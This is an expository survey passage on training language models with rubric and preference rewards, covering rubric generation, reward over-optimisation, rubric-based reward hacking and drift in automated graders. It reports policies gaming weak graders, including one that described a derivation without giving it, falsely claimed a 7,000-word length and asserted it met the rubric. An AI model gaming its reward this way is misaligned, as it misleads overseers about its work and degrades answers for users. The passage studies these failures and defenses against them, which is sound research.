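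Dhole and Agichtein (2026), in *RubricRAG*, found that the model Qwen3-14B wrote rubrics quite unlike the physicians' when it saw only a HealthBench question. When it also saw physicians' rubrics for 20 similar questions, its own were much closer to theirs and distinguished good answers from bad more accurately. However, a model had written the bad answers to satisfy the rubrics of unrelated questions, which made them easier to reject than a plausible answer with a dangerous omission.

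Another approach is to keep only the criteria that several models propose. *ConRub-Med* (Zhu, Xia and colleagues, 2026) had GPT-5 Mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 each propose 20 to 30 criteria per medical question, then used a fourth model to keep only those that all three had proposed in some form. Two medical experts rated 136 of these shared criteria and 136 from a single model, without knowing the source of the criteria. Both experts judged 99.3% of the shared criteria clinically relevant, compared with about 86% of the single model's.

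The experts rated only the criteria that remained after filtering, so the test can't detect what the filter removed. If only one of the three models had proposed the emailed notice, the filter would have removed that criterion. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge this risk.

Training with the agreed rubrics raised Qwen3-4B-Instruct to 32.7% on HealthBench-Hard, compared with 23.6% to 26.0% for rubrics from one model. Zhu and colleagues then had the grader mark each criterion 1 for correct content, 0 for missing content and −1 for wrong content, and averaged the marks. An answer that gets two points right and contradicts the third scores 1/3, the same as an answer that gets one right and omits the other two. Ordinary met-or-not-met marks would give the first answer 2/3. This change raised the result to 36.4%, and using pairwise comparisons to break ties when all eight answers in a group had exactly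 the same score raised it to 39.0%.

Between the untrained model and the final one, the HealthBench-Hard score rose by 32.7 points, while the average of the other five medical benchmarks rose by 0.4. Those five have fixed answers and mostly test knowledge, which this training was not designed to add. But because the gain appears almost entirely on the one test with automated rubric grading, it could reflect either better medical advice or answers better suited to that grader. Physicians would have to read the answers to determine which.

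### Experts who write guidance

In finance, a correct rubric may depend on current figures, so an expert would have to update it every few months. In *FinAutoRubric*, experts instead write reusable guidance on evidence, calculations and how to allocate points, and models apply it to each new question. One model researches the expected values and drafts the rubric, a model from a different company checks every source and calculation, and ordinary code rejects drafts that break the rules.

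In the blind comparison of generated and expert-written rubrics for 45 questions, each of the three analysts significantly preferred the generated rubrics. They were in-house analysts of the team that built the system, so they may share its idea of a good rubric even though the test was blind. They also saw no reference answers, which makes a wrong figure harder to spot. Some of their objections were differences in taste, such as whether a rubric should give points for intermediate steps.

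The generated rubrics matched 60.8% of the expert criteria, including the expected value, on one finance benchmark, 40.7% on a second and 80.8% on a third. The comparison also tested rubrics on ten finance tasks for which experts had graded three answers each. The generated rubrics agreed with the experts' ranking of the answers more often than any rival method, but the lead was within the margin of error, and each task had at most three pairs of answers to compare. Nobody has yet reported training a model on these rubrics.

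### Finding criteria in pairs of answers

The other source of criteria is comparing answers. People often notice what matters only when they see two answers side by side, and models may too. Rezaei and colleagues used such comparisons to extend rubrics during training. At each step, o3-mini compares an answer from the current policy with one from an earlier version, describes the differences, and writes new criteria for any that the rubric doesn't cover. Eight comparisons add about eight new criteria to the rubric for that prompt, after duplicates are removed.

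They justify the method with a bound on the harm that missing criteria can do. Suppose the true quality of an answer is a weighted sum of yes-or-no criteria, some in the rubric and some missing from it. Let $g_{\text{true}}$ be the direction in which training on the true quality would push the policy, and $g_{\text{rubric}}$ the direction in which the rubric pushes it. Then

$$\lVert g_{\text{true}} - g_{\text{rubric}} \rVert \le G \sum_{k\ \text{missing}} |w_k|,$$

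where $G$ depends on how strongly the policy's probabilities respond to its parameters. The reason is simple. Each missing mark is 0 or 1, so together the missing criteria can change an answer's reward by at most their total weight. In the two-memo example, the original rubric has 25 points available, and adding the missing criterion on the emailed notice at a weight of 10 would remove 10 from the sum. The bound assumes that the grader marks correctly and that quality really is a sum of separate points, which Sadler disputed for student work.

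The added criteria raised the score on the held-out science tasks from 39.2% to 41.5%. On AlpacaEval, where a model compares the policy's answers with another model's, the win rate rose from 46.4% to 55.0%. Most of that gain may come from answer length, because the length-corrected win rate rose only from 28.0% to 30.4%. The human-written rubrics had raised the uncorrected win rate from 30.0% to 46.4%, but the corrected rate stayed at about 28%.

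No expert chose between the answers in any of these pairs. The new criteria therefore record differences that o3-mini noticed and considered important.

### Training a rubric writer on expert choices

Lv, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation*, used real expert choices. They studied long research reports that AI agents write after searching the web, on topics including law, business, science and health. They generated several reports per question, discarded those with obvious faults, and kept the best two. Sixteen experts with at least a master's degree took turns comparing the pairs. Each of the 5,651 pairs received three votes, and the majority vote became the label.

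They then trained a model to write rubrics, as follows:

1. The model reads a question, without any reports, and writes several alternative rubrics with weighted criteria.
2. An automated grader scores both reports by each rubric. It rates every criterion from 1 to 10, rescales the ratings to run from 0 to 1, and takes their weighted average.
3. A rubric earns +1 if it gives the experts' preferred report the higher score, and −1 otherwise.
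4. Another automated grader rates the rubric for coherence and coverage, and a badly formatted rubric loses a point. The rubric's reward is a weighted sum of all three parts.
5. GRPO makes the rubrics with above-average rewards more likely, and the process repeats with the next question.

In the third step, the original five-criterion rubric would earn −1, because it scores memo A higher and lawyers prefer memo B. Suppose another rubric gives 5 points for checking whether the notice was valid, 3 for concluding that the client can't terminate yet, and 2 for warning about breach. If each memo gets full or zero marks on each criterion, memo A scores 0.5 and memo B 0.8, so this rubric earns +1. A rubric that rewarded any mention of the post office would also earn +1, but over thousands of questions that criterion would rarely predict the experts' choice, while checking the validity of documents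 might often do so.

The model writes its rubric before seeing any report, so it has to learn what experts in a field tend to care about. Lv and colleagues tested this on a tenth of the questions, which they held out from training.

| Method | Expert choices predicted |
|---|---|
| One general rubric for all questions | 48.8% |
| GPT-5 chooses between the reports | 59.9% |
| GPT-5 writes a rubric for each question | 60.8% |
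| Qwen3-30B-A3B writes a rubric, before this training | 58.5% |
| Same model, trained only on an automated grader's view of its rubrics | 61.5% |
| Same model, trained only on expert choices | 64.8% |
| Same model, trained on both | 65.7% |

With about 565 test pairs, each figure has a standard error of roughly two points. The rubric in the first row, which people designed for research reports in general, did no better than guessing. Expert choices improved the rubrics more than an automated grader's assessment of them did. GPT-5 did about equally well whether it compared the reports directly or wrote a rubric first, whereas every model did better by comparing in Yang and colleagues' legal tasks. The rubrics in the legal study were fixed and much older than the models, which may explain some of the difference.

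The trained rubric writer also provided useful rewards. Lv and colleagues trained a research agent with rubrics from different sources and tested it on DeepResearch Bench, a set of 100 research questions. Its overall score was 41.8 without this training, 43.4 with rubrics by GPT-5, and 49.3 with rubrics by the trained writer. Automated graders produced these scores, so we don't know whether the 16 experts would have preferred the new reports. The comparison also leaves out the most obvious alternative, a reward model fitted to the same 5,000 or so pairs.

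### How close 65.7% is to an expert

The rubrics agreed with the majority of three experts 65.7% of the time, while two experts who judged the same pair of reports agreed with each other 71.4% of the time. Lv and colleagues treat the 71.4% as a practical upper limit and conclude that their rubrics close most of the gap. But the two figures aren't directly comparable, because a majority of three is usually easier to predict than one expert's judgement.

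The right comparison is with a fourth expert who tries to match the majority. The data don't include one, but the possible range follows from the 71.4%. At one extreme, experts always agree on 42.8% of pairs and toss a coin on the rest. A fourth expert would then match the majority 71.4% of the time, and no method could do better. At the other extreme, every pair has a better report and each expert independently recognises it with the same probability $a$. From

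$$a^2 + (1-a)^2 = 0.714$$

it follows that $a$ is about 0.83. The majority of three is then right 92% of the time, a fourth expert matches it 77.5% of the time, and a perfect method would reach 92%.

So a single expert would score between 71.4% and 77.5% on the test where the trained rubrics scored 65.7%. Chance would give 50%, and the rubrics' margin above that is between 57% and 73% of an expert's. Lv and colleagues believe the remaining errors are mostly unavoidable, but that depends on how many of the pairs were real toss-ups. Having the same experts judge some pairs again would help settle this.

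### One scale for both methods

This test can be applied to any method that scores answers. For $n$ held-out pairs, let $y_c$ be the answer that experts chose, $y_r$ the one they rejected, and $S$ a method's score. The method's accuracy is

$$\text{Acc}(S) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big(\mathbf{1}[S(y_c) > S(y_r)] + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbf{1}[S(y_c) = S(y_r)]\Big).$$

$S$ can be a reward model's output or a rubric score given by a grader or a professional, regardless of who wrote the rubric. Another expert's choices also fit the formula. Rubric scores and preference labels usually take different forms, but here both predict the same thing, so their accuracies are directly comparable. On the research reports, one expert's label would be about 6 to 12 points more accurate than the best automated rubric grading.

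This scale favours preference labels because it uses experts' choices as the reference standard, and it gives a higher score for matching any bias in those choices, such as one towards length. In Yang and colleagues' main experiment, lawyers chose the longer memo about two-thirds of the time, so always picking the longer memo would have predicted their choices about as well as Lv and colleagues' rubrics predict their experts' choices. A held-out test should therefore report the accuracy of this length rule alongside that of the rubrics and the reward model, which Lv and colleagues' main comparison does not do.

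Held-out accuracy also may not carry over to the new kinds of answers a policy writes as it trains, so Rezaei and colleagues kept adding criteria.

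## Training experiments in which the reward rises and quality does not

Agreement tests evaluate a grader on answers collected before training, but training changes the answers. The policy moves towards answers that the grader overrates, and after enough steps it may write mostly those. Mistakes that were rare in those tests can therefore matter more than the grader's average accuracy.

*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) illustrates this with three answers whose true acceptability is 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4. The reward mixes acceptability with an irrelevant feature that is strongest in the third answer, so the answers score 0.62, 0.48 and 0.64. If the starting policy writes them 69%, 30% and 1% of the time, the reward orders about 95% of pairs of different answers correctly, which would pass most agreement tests. Whether training on this reward improves the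 answers depends on β, the weight of the penalty for moving away from the starting policy. Under mild optimisation, with β at 0.1, the share of the best answer rises to 89% and average acceptability rises from about 0.80 to 0.86. Under strong optimisation, with β at 0.003, the worst answer takes a 92% share and the average falls to 0.44. *Chasing the Tail* (2025) argues that the result depends on how accurate the reward is among the highest-quality answers, and a sample of ordinary answers contains few of those.

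### Over-optimised reward models

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured this effect for preference labels. Human labels would have cost too much, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters to label 100,000 pairs of answers, and trained smaller reward models on those labels. They optimised against the smaller models by reinforcement learning or by best-of-n sampling, in which a policy writes n answers and the reward model picks one. With both methods, the large model's score rose and then fell while the small model's score kept rising.

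Let $d$ be the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised policy and its starting point, and let $a$ and $b$ be fitted constants. The large model's scores followed

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n} = d(a - b\,d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}} = d(a - b \log d).$$

In best-of-n sampling, the score peaks at a distance of $d = a/2b$ from the starting policy and returns to its starting level at twice that distance. More labels gave better results and less over-optimisation, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the small reward models were barely better than chance. The lawyers in *JudgmentBench* made 1,530 choices, below that threshold, though reward models built on today's language models may need fewer. The KL penalty helped only as stopping early would, and it did not improve the large model's score at a given distance from the starting policy.

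Plain noise can't explain the fall. If the reward model's score is true quality $X$ plus independent noise $Z$, both normally distributed with mean zero, then

$$\mathbb{E}[X \mid X + Z = s] = s\,\frac{\mathrm{Var}(X)}{\mathrm{Var}(X) + \mathrm{Var}(Z)}.$$

If the noise in the reward has half the variance of quality, two-thirds of every point of reward gained is a real improvement, and quality never drops. Quality falls only if there is some other kind of error, such as a bias that grows as answers become more unusual. By this reasoning, random disagreement among professionals mostly makes training less efficient, but a bias they share, such as a preference for longer answers, could make it harmful.

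Direct preference optimisation has no separate reward model, but it has the same problem. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) used GPT-4's judgements to measure quality and found that the formula for over-optimisation in reinforcement learning also fits direct alignment methods. Correcting for length did not remove the over-optimisation and may have made it worse.

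Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, worked out how much improvement a given number of comparisons can support. With $M$ comparisons and a limit of $K$ on the KL divergence, the attainable gain grows roughly as

$$\sqrt{\min\{\log M,\, K\}}.$$

The attainable gain depends so weakly on $M$ because $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ answers. A policy can at best find the best of those, and the best of $N$ normally distributed values is only about $\sigma\sqrt{2 \ln N}$ above the average. The formula closely fitted experiments with up to 300,000 comparisons, again with a large reward model in place of people. It implies that going from 3,000 comparisons to 300,000 raises the attainable gain by only about 25%. At roughly $16 per attorney judgement, the cost would rise from $48,000 to $4.8 million.

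*Analyzing and Improving Fine-grained Preference Optimization in Medical LVLMs* (2026) studies models that answer questions about medical images. Because expert choices are expensive, developers often treat a reference answer as preferred and the model's own answer as rejected. The reference answers tend to be shorter and more structured. After direct preference optimisation on such pairs, the model separated preferred from rejected answers well and copied the length of the references, but its medical accuracy stayed low. Having physicians choose between two answers by the same model would avoid this confusion of style with correctness, but the physicians could introduce a length bias of their own, as the lawyers in *JudgmentBench* probably did.

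### A weak grader and a strong one

In rubric training, the policy can exploit the automated grader in the same way. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 12,519 medical and 19,806 science prompts, using rubrics from RubricHub, a large collection of model-written rubrics. In each field, they trained one policy with GPT-4o-mini as the grader and another with GPT-OSS-120B, a stronger model that costs much more to run. A panel of three reference models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) then marked the policies' answers by the same rubrics, and these marks were not used in training.

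The weak grader, GPT-4o-mini, performs reasonably well on ordinary answers. Mahmoud and colleagues compared model graders with medical experts on about 3,200 marks of answers by GPT-4 models. GPT-4o-mini had a macro F1 of 0.763, compared with 0.802 for GPT-OSS-120B and 0.797 to 0.809 for the panel members. Physicians marking HealthBench answers agree with each other at a macro F1 of 0.57 to 0.73. The tasks differ, but a developer who judged graders against the agreement between experts could easily have accepted GPT-4o-mini. Gunjal and colleagues used the same model to grade their training answers.

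To track what went wrong, Mahmoud and colleagues define an exploitation rate, which is the weighted share of newly credited criteria that the whole panel rejects:

$$E_t = \frac{\sum_k w_k N_k J_k}{\sum_k w_k N_k}.$$

$N_k$ is 1 if the training grader marks criterion $k$ as met at step $t$ but did not 25 steps earlier. $J_k$ is 1 if all three panel members mark it as not met, and $w_k$ is its weight. The sums run over all criteria for 300 test prompts. Suppose a policy is learning to write the termination memo and newly gets credit for the 30-day rule (9 points), the warning about breach (6 points) and the interest on the bill (2 points). If all three panel members find no warning in the memo, the exploitation rate is 6/17, or 35%. If one member finds it, the rate is zero.

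| Training grader | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Rose from 39% to 65% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

The rate can rise even if the policy earns no more undeserved credit than before, because the policy may have run out of deserved credit to earn, leaving grading errors as a larger share of the new credit. Other measures do suggest that the later training was wasted or harmful. In the medical run with GPT-4o-mini, the panel's score rose from 0.246 to 0.379 by step 250, then fell to 0.360 by step 450, although the training reward kept rising. On HealthBench, with physicians' rubrics and GPT-4.1 as the grader, the same policy rose from 0.214 to 0.293 by step 200, then fell to 0.277, losing about a fifth of its gain. The policy trained with GPT-OSS-120B ended at 0.316.

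The weak grader was therefore useful for about the first half of the run. The panel gave higher scores to larger policies, with 14 and 32 billion parameters, but their exploitation rates rose by about as much. Mahmoud and colleagues ran each setting only once, so some of the differences may be due to chance.

The panel is also not a group of experts, and its members may share blind spots with the training graders. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) avoid this problem by planting known biases in a grader, so they know exactly which credit is undeserved and can see when the policy starts to exploit it. They can also compare how easily a policy discovers each bias and how far it can exploit it.

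### Three kinds of grading error

Mahmoud and colleagues sorted all 53,447 cases in which the training grader credited a criterion and the panel unanimously rejected it. The examples in the table are invented and use the memo about the unpaid supplier.

| Error | Share | Criterion | What the memo contains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepting part of a compound criterion | 36.0% | States the 30-day period and when it starts | Only the 30-day period |
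| Treating implied content as stated | 34.6% | Explains why terminating early would be a breach | Only advice to wait |
| Matching too loosely | 29.4% | States that notices must go by registered post | A remark that notices must be in writing |

In the actual runs, the graders accepted a list of examples when the criterion required at least three to be explained, and accepted a recommendation without the required reason. GPT-4o-mini made about seven times as many errors as GPT-OSS-120B, but the types of error occurred in nearly the same proportions. GPT-5.4 described each error and a smaller model classified the descriptions, so some of that similarity may come from how those two models describe and classify errors.

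The largest group should be partly avoidable. The drafting rules in *PRBench* require each criterion to test one thing, so the grader would have no compound criteria to accept when a response meets only part of them.

### Accurate grading of an incomplete rubric

A stronger grader can't make up for what a rubric leaves out. Mahmoud and colleagues compared the original model's answers to 500 medical prompts with those of the policy trained with the strong grader. The three panel models preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts when they judged by the rubric, but preferred the original model on 78.4% when they judged without one. On the 432 prompts where neither judgement was a tie, the trained policy won 373 comparisons with the rubric and the original model won 355 without it.

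The rubric-free judges also rated both sets of answers from 1 to 7.

| Quality | Original model | Trained policy |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

Mahmoud and colleagues attribute this mainly to criteria that reward an answer for mentioning something. These criteria carry 90.2% of the rubrics' weight, while those that require an answer to be correct or to avoid something carry 8.6%. Listing the facts an answer should contain is much easier than listing all the ways it could mislead. During training, the rate at which answers met the mentioning criteria rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the rate for the others fell slightly, from 51.6% to 49.6%. The rate of safety disclaimers rose from 25.6% to 60.4%. The average answer grew from 2,086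 to 5,778 characters and contained more false claims.

These are correlations, because Mahmoud and colleagues did not train another policy on rubrics with more penalties. Dropping the deductions improved GPT-5.4's rankings in *JudgmentBench*, but its longer outputs were better by design.

No physician judged these answers. The rubric-free judges were models, instructed to count false claims, rate conciseness, and score a long list with several errors below a shorter, fully accurate answer. These instructions favoured the original model's shorter answers. Physicians might agree with them in principle, but the answers that clinicians chose in *MedArena* tended to be longer than those they rejected, so physicians might have liked the trained policy better than the models did. They might also have found medical errors that all three models missed. The experiment shows that models reach opposite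 verdicts with and without the rubric, but not which verdict physicians would share.

The conflict was weaker on HealthBench. The rubric favoured the trained policy and the rubric-free judges favoured the original model on 33.0% of the prompts without ties, compared with 70.4% on the first set. Mahmoud and colleagues point out that HealthBench rubrics are more balanced, with 22.5% of their weight on correctness and avoidance. That can't be the whole explanation, because the rubric-free judges never saw the rubrics, yet their overall rating dropped by only 0.24 points on HealthBench, compared with 1.02 on the first set. The same policy, trained on RubricHub, wrote shorter answers to the HealthBench prompts, averaging 3,444 characters, which probably left less for the judges to object to.

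### Dropping criteria at random

A policy can learn to exploit a rubric when the same criteria earn points at every training step. To counter this, *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) removes a random share of each rubric's criteria at every step. It scores all 16 answers to a prompt with the same reduced rubric so that their scores stay comparable.

On average, dropout does not change the direction of training, but it makes some rewards noisier than others. Suppose an answer leads its group by 10 points before any criteria are dropped. If one criterion supplies the whole lead and has a 50% chance of being dropped, the lead is either 10 or 0, with a standard deviation of 5. If ten criteria supply one point each and are dropped independently at the same rate, the standard deviation is about 1.6. The reward is therefore noisier for a trick that satisfies one heavily weighted criterion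 than for an answer that is better in many ways. Yang, Guo and colleagues offer this as intuition and have not established it as the mechanism.

Qwen3 models were trained with GPT-4o-mini as the grader, and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which costs about 20 times as much, checked the answers every 20 steps. The medical test was HealthBench-Hard, and the science test was ResearchQA. The table shows the scores Claude gave the 8-billion-parameter model.

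| Test | Criteria dropped | Peak score | Average over steps 400–600 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | None | 31.2% | 28.2% |
| Medicine | About 50% | 31.5% | 30.1% |
| Science | None | 67.5% | 50.4% |
| Science | About 50% | 69.8% | 57.4% |

Dropout slowed the decline without stopping it. On the science test, the score still fell 16.4 points from its peak, compared with 21.5 points without dropout. In both fields, stopping the run without dropout at its peak would have produced a better model than training with dropout to the end.

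Most settings had only one run, so their results may not replicate. The 4-billion-parameter model with 50% dropout had two medical runs, which averaged 26.2% and 23.1%, against 23.2% without dropout. The reported gain of 3.0 points comes from the first run and disappears in the second.

Near-duplicate criteria weaken dropout, because one copy can still reward a trick after another is dropped. If three criteria state the same requirement and each has a 50% chance of being dropped, all three are dropped together only one time in eight. Yang, Guo and colleagues therefore also tried grouping similar criteria and dropping each group as a block. They report further gains of 0.8 to 2.8 points, but the largest gain is measured against the weaker of the two medical runs.

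Dropout helps with rubric grading, specifically against tricks that earn reward at every step. It can't add a missing criterion, so the original rubric for the two memos still won't cover the emailed notice, however many criteria it drops.

The training reward does not show when quality has peaked, so developers need another way to tell when to stop. Mahmoud and colleagues propose a check that needs no panel. The policy writes answers with the rubric in view, and the developer compares the probabilities the policy assigns to those answers with and without the rubric. The gap shrinks while the policy is learning what the rubric requires. Across the four main runs, this measure correlated with the panel's score at 0.91 to 0.97. Because it also relies on the rubric, it would not detect that a policy was getting better at satisfying an incomplete one.

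### Repairing rubrics before training

*Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system, RubricArmor, that looks for missing and vague criteria before training begins. One model writes an answer that meets every criterion of a draft rubric but contains a serious defect. A second model confirms the defect, and a third revises the rubric. The system keeps the revision only if the bad answer now loses points and a reviewing model approves the new criteria. It repeats this process for up to seven rounds. In one example, the original rubric checks only the name of France's capital, so an answer that correctly names Paris but places it in Asia meets every criterion.

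On nine sets of general-purpose answer pairs, accuracy in picking the better answer was 77.1% with the repaired rubrics, 70.1% with the unrepaired ones and 74.0% with the best rival method. Both parts of the attack contributed, since accuracy was only 71.7% when the model described possible defects without writing an answer, and 72.8% when it wrote answers without deliberate defects. The rubrics hardly grew, so the improvement came from better criteria rather than additional ones.

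Yang, Zhang and colleagues then trained three small models with the rubrics. With GPT-4.1 as judge, the smallest model's length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval rose from 15.6% to 18.2% with unrepaired rubrics and to 24.3% with repaired ones. They call this indirect evidence against reward hacking because they did not track whether quality fell as training continued.

RubricArmor addresses the case where a rubric omits something important. It searches for answers like Memo A, which gets full marks despite a fatal mistake. But the attacking model would have to detect that an emailed notice is invalid, and Szymanski and colleagues found that the models in their study missed dangers that dietitians saw at once. It might make more sense to have professionals write or confirm the attacks for specialist work, though nobody seems to have tested this.

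### Requiring quoted support

Some policies learn to claim in their answers that they have met the criteria. In *OPD Before RL*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) first trained a model to imitate answers by a larger model that had seen the rubric and been told to maximise the score. They then trained it further with rubric rewards on science questions. When asked to derive a probability distribution from physics, the policy described a derivation without giving one, claimed that its answer was at least 7,000 words long and added that it "meets the rubric criteria". The grader, Qwen3-32B, gave the answer full marks.

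By step 600, a keyword search flagged 75.2% of this policy's answers for such claims. Wang, Shi and colleagues had the same grader mark the flagged answers again, with instructions to give no credit for claims alone and to quote supporting text for each content criterion. This lowered the policy's average score from 0.830 to 0.422, and a further check that the quotations contained real content lowered it to 0.404. The experiment doesn't show how much of the first drop came from asking for quotations and how much from warning the grader about empty claims.

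A different preparation for rubric training seemed to prevent the problem. The model wrote its own answers, and the larger model, which could see the rubric, supplied probabilities for each next word. After the same rubric training, the keyword search flagged only 1.7% of the model's answers, and regrading those lowered its average score only from 0.894 to 0.889. Regrading so few answers could hardly have changed the average much, so the small drop is not very reassuring. When GPT-4o-mini applied the stricter rules to every answer on held-out questions, the smallest model scored 0.735 with the new preparation and 0.682 with the old one.

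Requiring the grader to quote support from the answer helps correct its errors, particularly treating implied content as stated. It does not make up for criteria missing from the rubric, and a grader can quote a false statement as easily as a true one. Wang, Shi and colleagues used this method to regrade and test answers, but did not train a policy with it as the reward.

### Updating criteria and labels

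The remaining remedy is to update the standard as the policy changes. For rubrics, Rezaei and colleagues' method adds criteria during training, which can address both omissions and new ways of exploiting the rubric. Shan and Shao warn that when the rubric and the policy change together, each may reinforce the other's mistakes. The criteria can also drift from their original purpose if a model selects the new ones.

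Developers who use preference labels can collect new comparisons of the policy's latest answers and retrain the reward model on them. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) simulated this with a large reward model in place of people. Over-optimisation decreased over successive rounds as the reward models improved, but the benefit levelled off after about three rounds and over-optimisation never disappeared. If professionals did the labelling, developers would have to pay them for new comparisons each round.

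## Studies of drift in graders and criteria

New criteria and labels make it harder to compare scores from different dates. Suppose the average score of a model's legal memos falls from 72 to 65 over three months. The memos may have got worse, the provider may have updated the automated grader, the lawyers who supply reference scores may have become stricter, or someone may have changed the criteria. A team can't tell which from the average alone, so it has to vary one factor at a time and hold the others fixed.

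| Possible change | Test that isolates it |
|---|---|
| Automated grader | The current version rescores old answers by the old rubric |
| Human raters | Current raters judge old answers again, mixed in with new ones |
| Criteria | One grader marks the same answers by the old and the new criteria |
| Answers | One version of the grader scores old and new answers by one rubric |

### Twelve essay graders

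Sunkavalli's audit *LLM Judges as Raters* (August 2026) contains the most detailed measurements of automated graders as raters. Sunkavalli fixed the hypotheses and analysis in advance, then had 12 models from four providers score 2,377 student essays three times each. Of these, 977 were Portuguese practice essays for Brazil's national secondary school exam, scored from 0 to 1,000, and the other 1,400 were in English.

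On the Portuguese essays, the most lenient model scored 30 points above the human reference on average and the harshest scored 189 below it, a spread of 219 points. All 12 correlations with the human scores still fell between .47 and .56, because correlation ignores differences in average severity. Trained raters differed much less than models on the English essays, where two trained raters' averages were about 1% of the scale apart and the models' averages spanned 15% to 33% of it. The range tends to be wider for eleven models than for two raters, but the models' standard deviation was also 8 to 15 times what the trained pair would imply.

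Five pairs of models were successive versions or generations, and severity changed in all five by more than chance would explain.

| Change of grader | Change in average score (of 1,000) |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 to 4.5 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 | −133 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.6 | −19 |
| Nova Lite to Nova 2 Lite | +125 |
| Llama 3.3 to Llama 4 | −71 |

The direction isn't consistent even within the Sonnet family. When Sonnet 4.6 replaced 4.5, the correlation with human scores rose slightly, from .51 to .53, but average scores fell by about three-quarters of a standard deviation, which would have looked like the same students getting worse. A team that watched only correlation would have missed this drop and taken the new version for a small improvement.

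Several of Sunkavalli's hypotheses failed. Correcting for severity did not change which graders ranked best by weighted kappa. The largest reversal was 0.029, and chance alone could produce 0.107. Sunkavalli also expected new grader versions to change severity but not weighted kappa, yet kappa clearly changed in four of the five cases. Tracking kappa would therefore have revealed most of these changes, though not whether the new grader was harsher or more lenient. On three of the four English essay sets, the best model came no closer to a trained rater's scores than a second trained rater did. Averaging repeated scores made them more stable but not more accurate.

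The sizes of these shifts probably don't carry over to legal or medical answers, because students wrote the essays and the human scores for the Portuguese ones came from websites that correct practice essays. The sizes also depend on the rubric. When Sunkavalli replaced the five-part rubric with a single overall score on some of the same essays, severity moved by up to 0.79 standard deviations, depending on the model.

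### Origin, weighting and resolution

An average can't show everything that changes with a new version. Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, a study from October 2026, describe a grader's score for an answer $x$ as

$$s(x) = g\big(w \cdot z(x) + b\big).$$

Here $z(x)$ is the grader's assessment of the answer on each criterion, $w$ contains the criterion weights, $b$ sets the origin of the scale, and $g$ turns the result into the reported score. A new version can change any of these.

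Suppose, for example, that a grader scores the two memos on the unpaid supplier, giving memo A 4 for legal accuracy and 8 for completeness, and memo B 8 for accuracy and 5 for completeness. The old version weights accuracy at 0.7 and completeness at 0.3.

| What the new version changes | Memo A | Memo B | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 5.2 | 7.1 | None |
| Origin: every score falls by 1 | 4.2 | 6.1 | Recalibrate |
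| Weighting: the two weights swap | 6.8 | 5.9 | Rescore the old answers |
| Resolution: nearly everything gets a 6 | 6 | 6 | Don't use the new version |

No formula applied to the old scores can recover a new ranking, because two answers with the same old score may now deserve different scores. For example, if every answer got a 6, any formula would give them all the same new score.

Zhang and Yang tested three swaps of open-weight grading models on a set of 348 machine-learning research proposals. Moving from Qwen 3.5 to 3.6 mostly shifted scores uniformly, making them about a third of a standard deviation more lenient. Gemma 4 scored weak proposals 0.80 standard deviations lower than Gemma 3 did and strong ones 0.43 higher, and these shifts nearly cancelled out in the average.

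The third swap, from Mistral-Small 3.1 to 3.2, was the worst. The new version gave 93% of proposals the same score, and 59% of the top 30% changed. Only 14 of those 59 percentage points exceed the change seen when rescoring with an unchanged version, so the old grader was already noisy. The narrower spread of scores is the firmer finding. Mistral 3.2 still wrote specific comments on each proposal and, when asked only to list defects, found more in flawed proposals than in sound ones, but it failed to turn its assessments into distinct scores. Rewording the prompt restored some of the spread, and the problem did not appear on a set of code reviews.

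When Zhang and Yang gave both versions the same extracted facts about each proposal, the gap narrowed by only about 0.06 standard deviations, which was not distinguishable from zero. This suggests that the gap does not arise mainly because the new versions contain more knowledge, though Zhang and Yang did not test facts selected by experts.

The three changes would also have different effects in training. GRPO compares answers to the same prompt, so a new origin does no harm as long as one version scores the whole group. New weights would push the policy towards different answers. A loss of resolution may leave the policy nothing to learn from, because all the answers in a group may tie. If each answer independently has a 93% chance of getting a particular score, all eight answers in a group get that score 56% of the time.

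Zhang and Yang propose a check of about 200 grader calls before a new version of the grader goes into use. The team should reject the new version if more than half its scores are identical or if it barely separates sound work from flawed work. If the old and new versions' rankings differ more from each other than either version's ranking changes on a rerun, the team should rescore everything or keep the old version. If the only problem is that the versions place more than 10% of items on opposite sides of the cut-off, recalibration should be enough.

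On the full set of proposals, all three swaps changed the ranking by more than a rerun did, including the Qwen swap, which Zhang and Yang class as mainly a change of origin. Recalibration alone is therefore unlikely to be enough very often for a team that selects individual items. Zhang and Yang also set the thresholds after they had most of the data. In a later test on the change from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5, the check indicated recalibration, which reduced disagreement at the cut-off from 33% to 19%.

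### Telling a changed grader from a changed system

A team monitoring a live product may not know that its grader has changed. *Who Drifted* (Li, June 2026) gives a method for telling whether a fall in scores comes from the product or the grader. The method depends on anchor items, which are fixed answers that people have already scored.

1. Before monitoring starts, the grader scores about 200 anchors, and the team records the average gap between its scores and the human ones.
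2. A cheap grader scores every new answer and the main grader scores a sample of them. The system alarm goes off if quality falls below its earlier level.
3. After every fifth new answer, the main grader also rescores one anchor, chosen at random.
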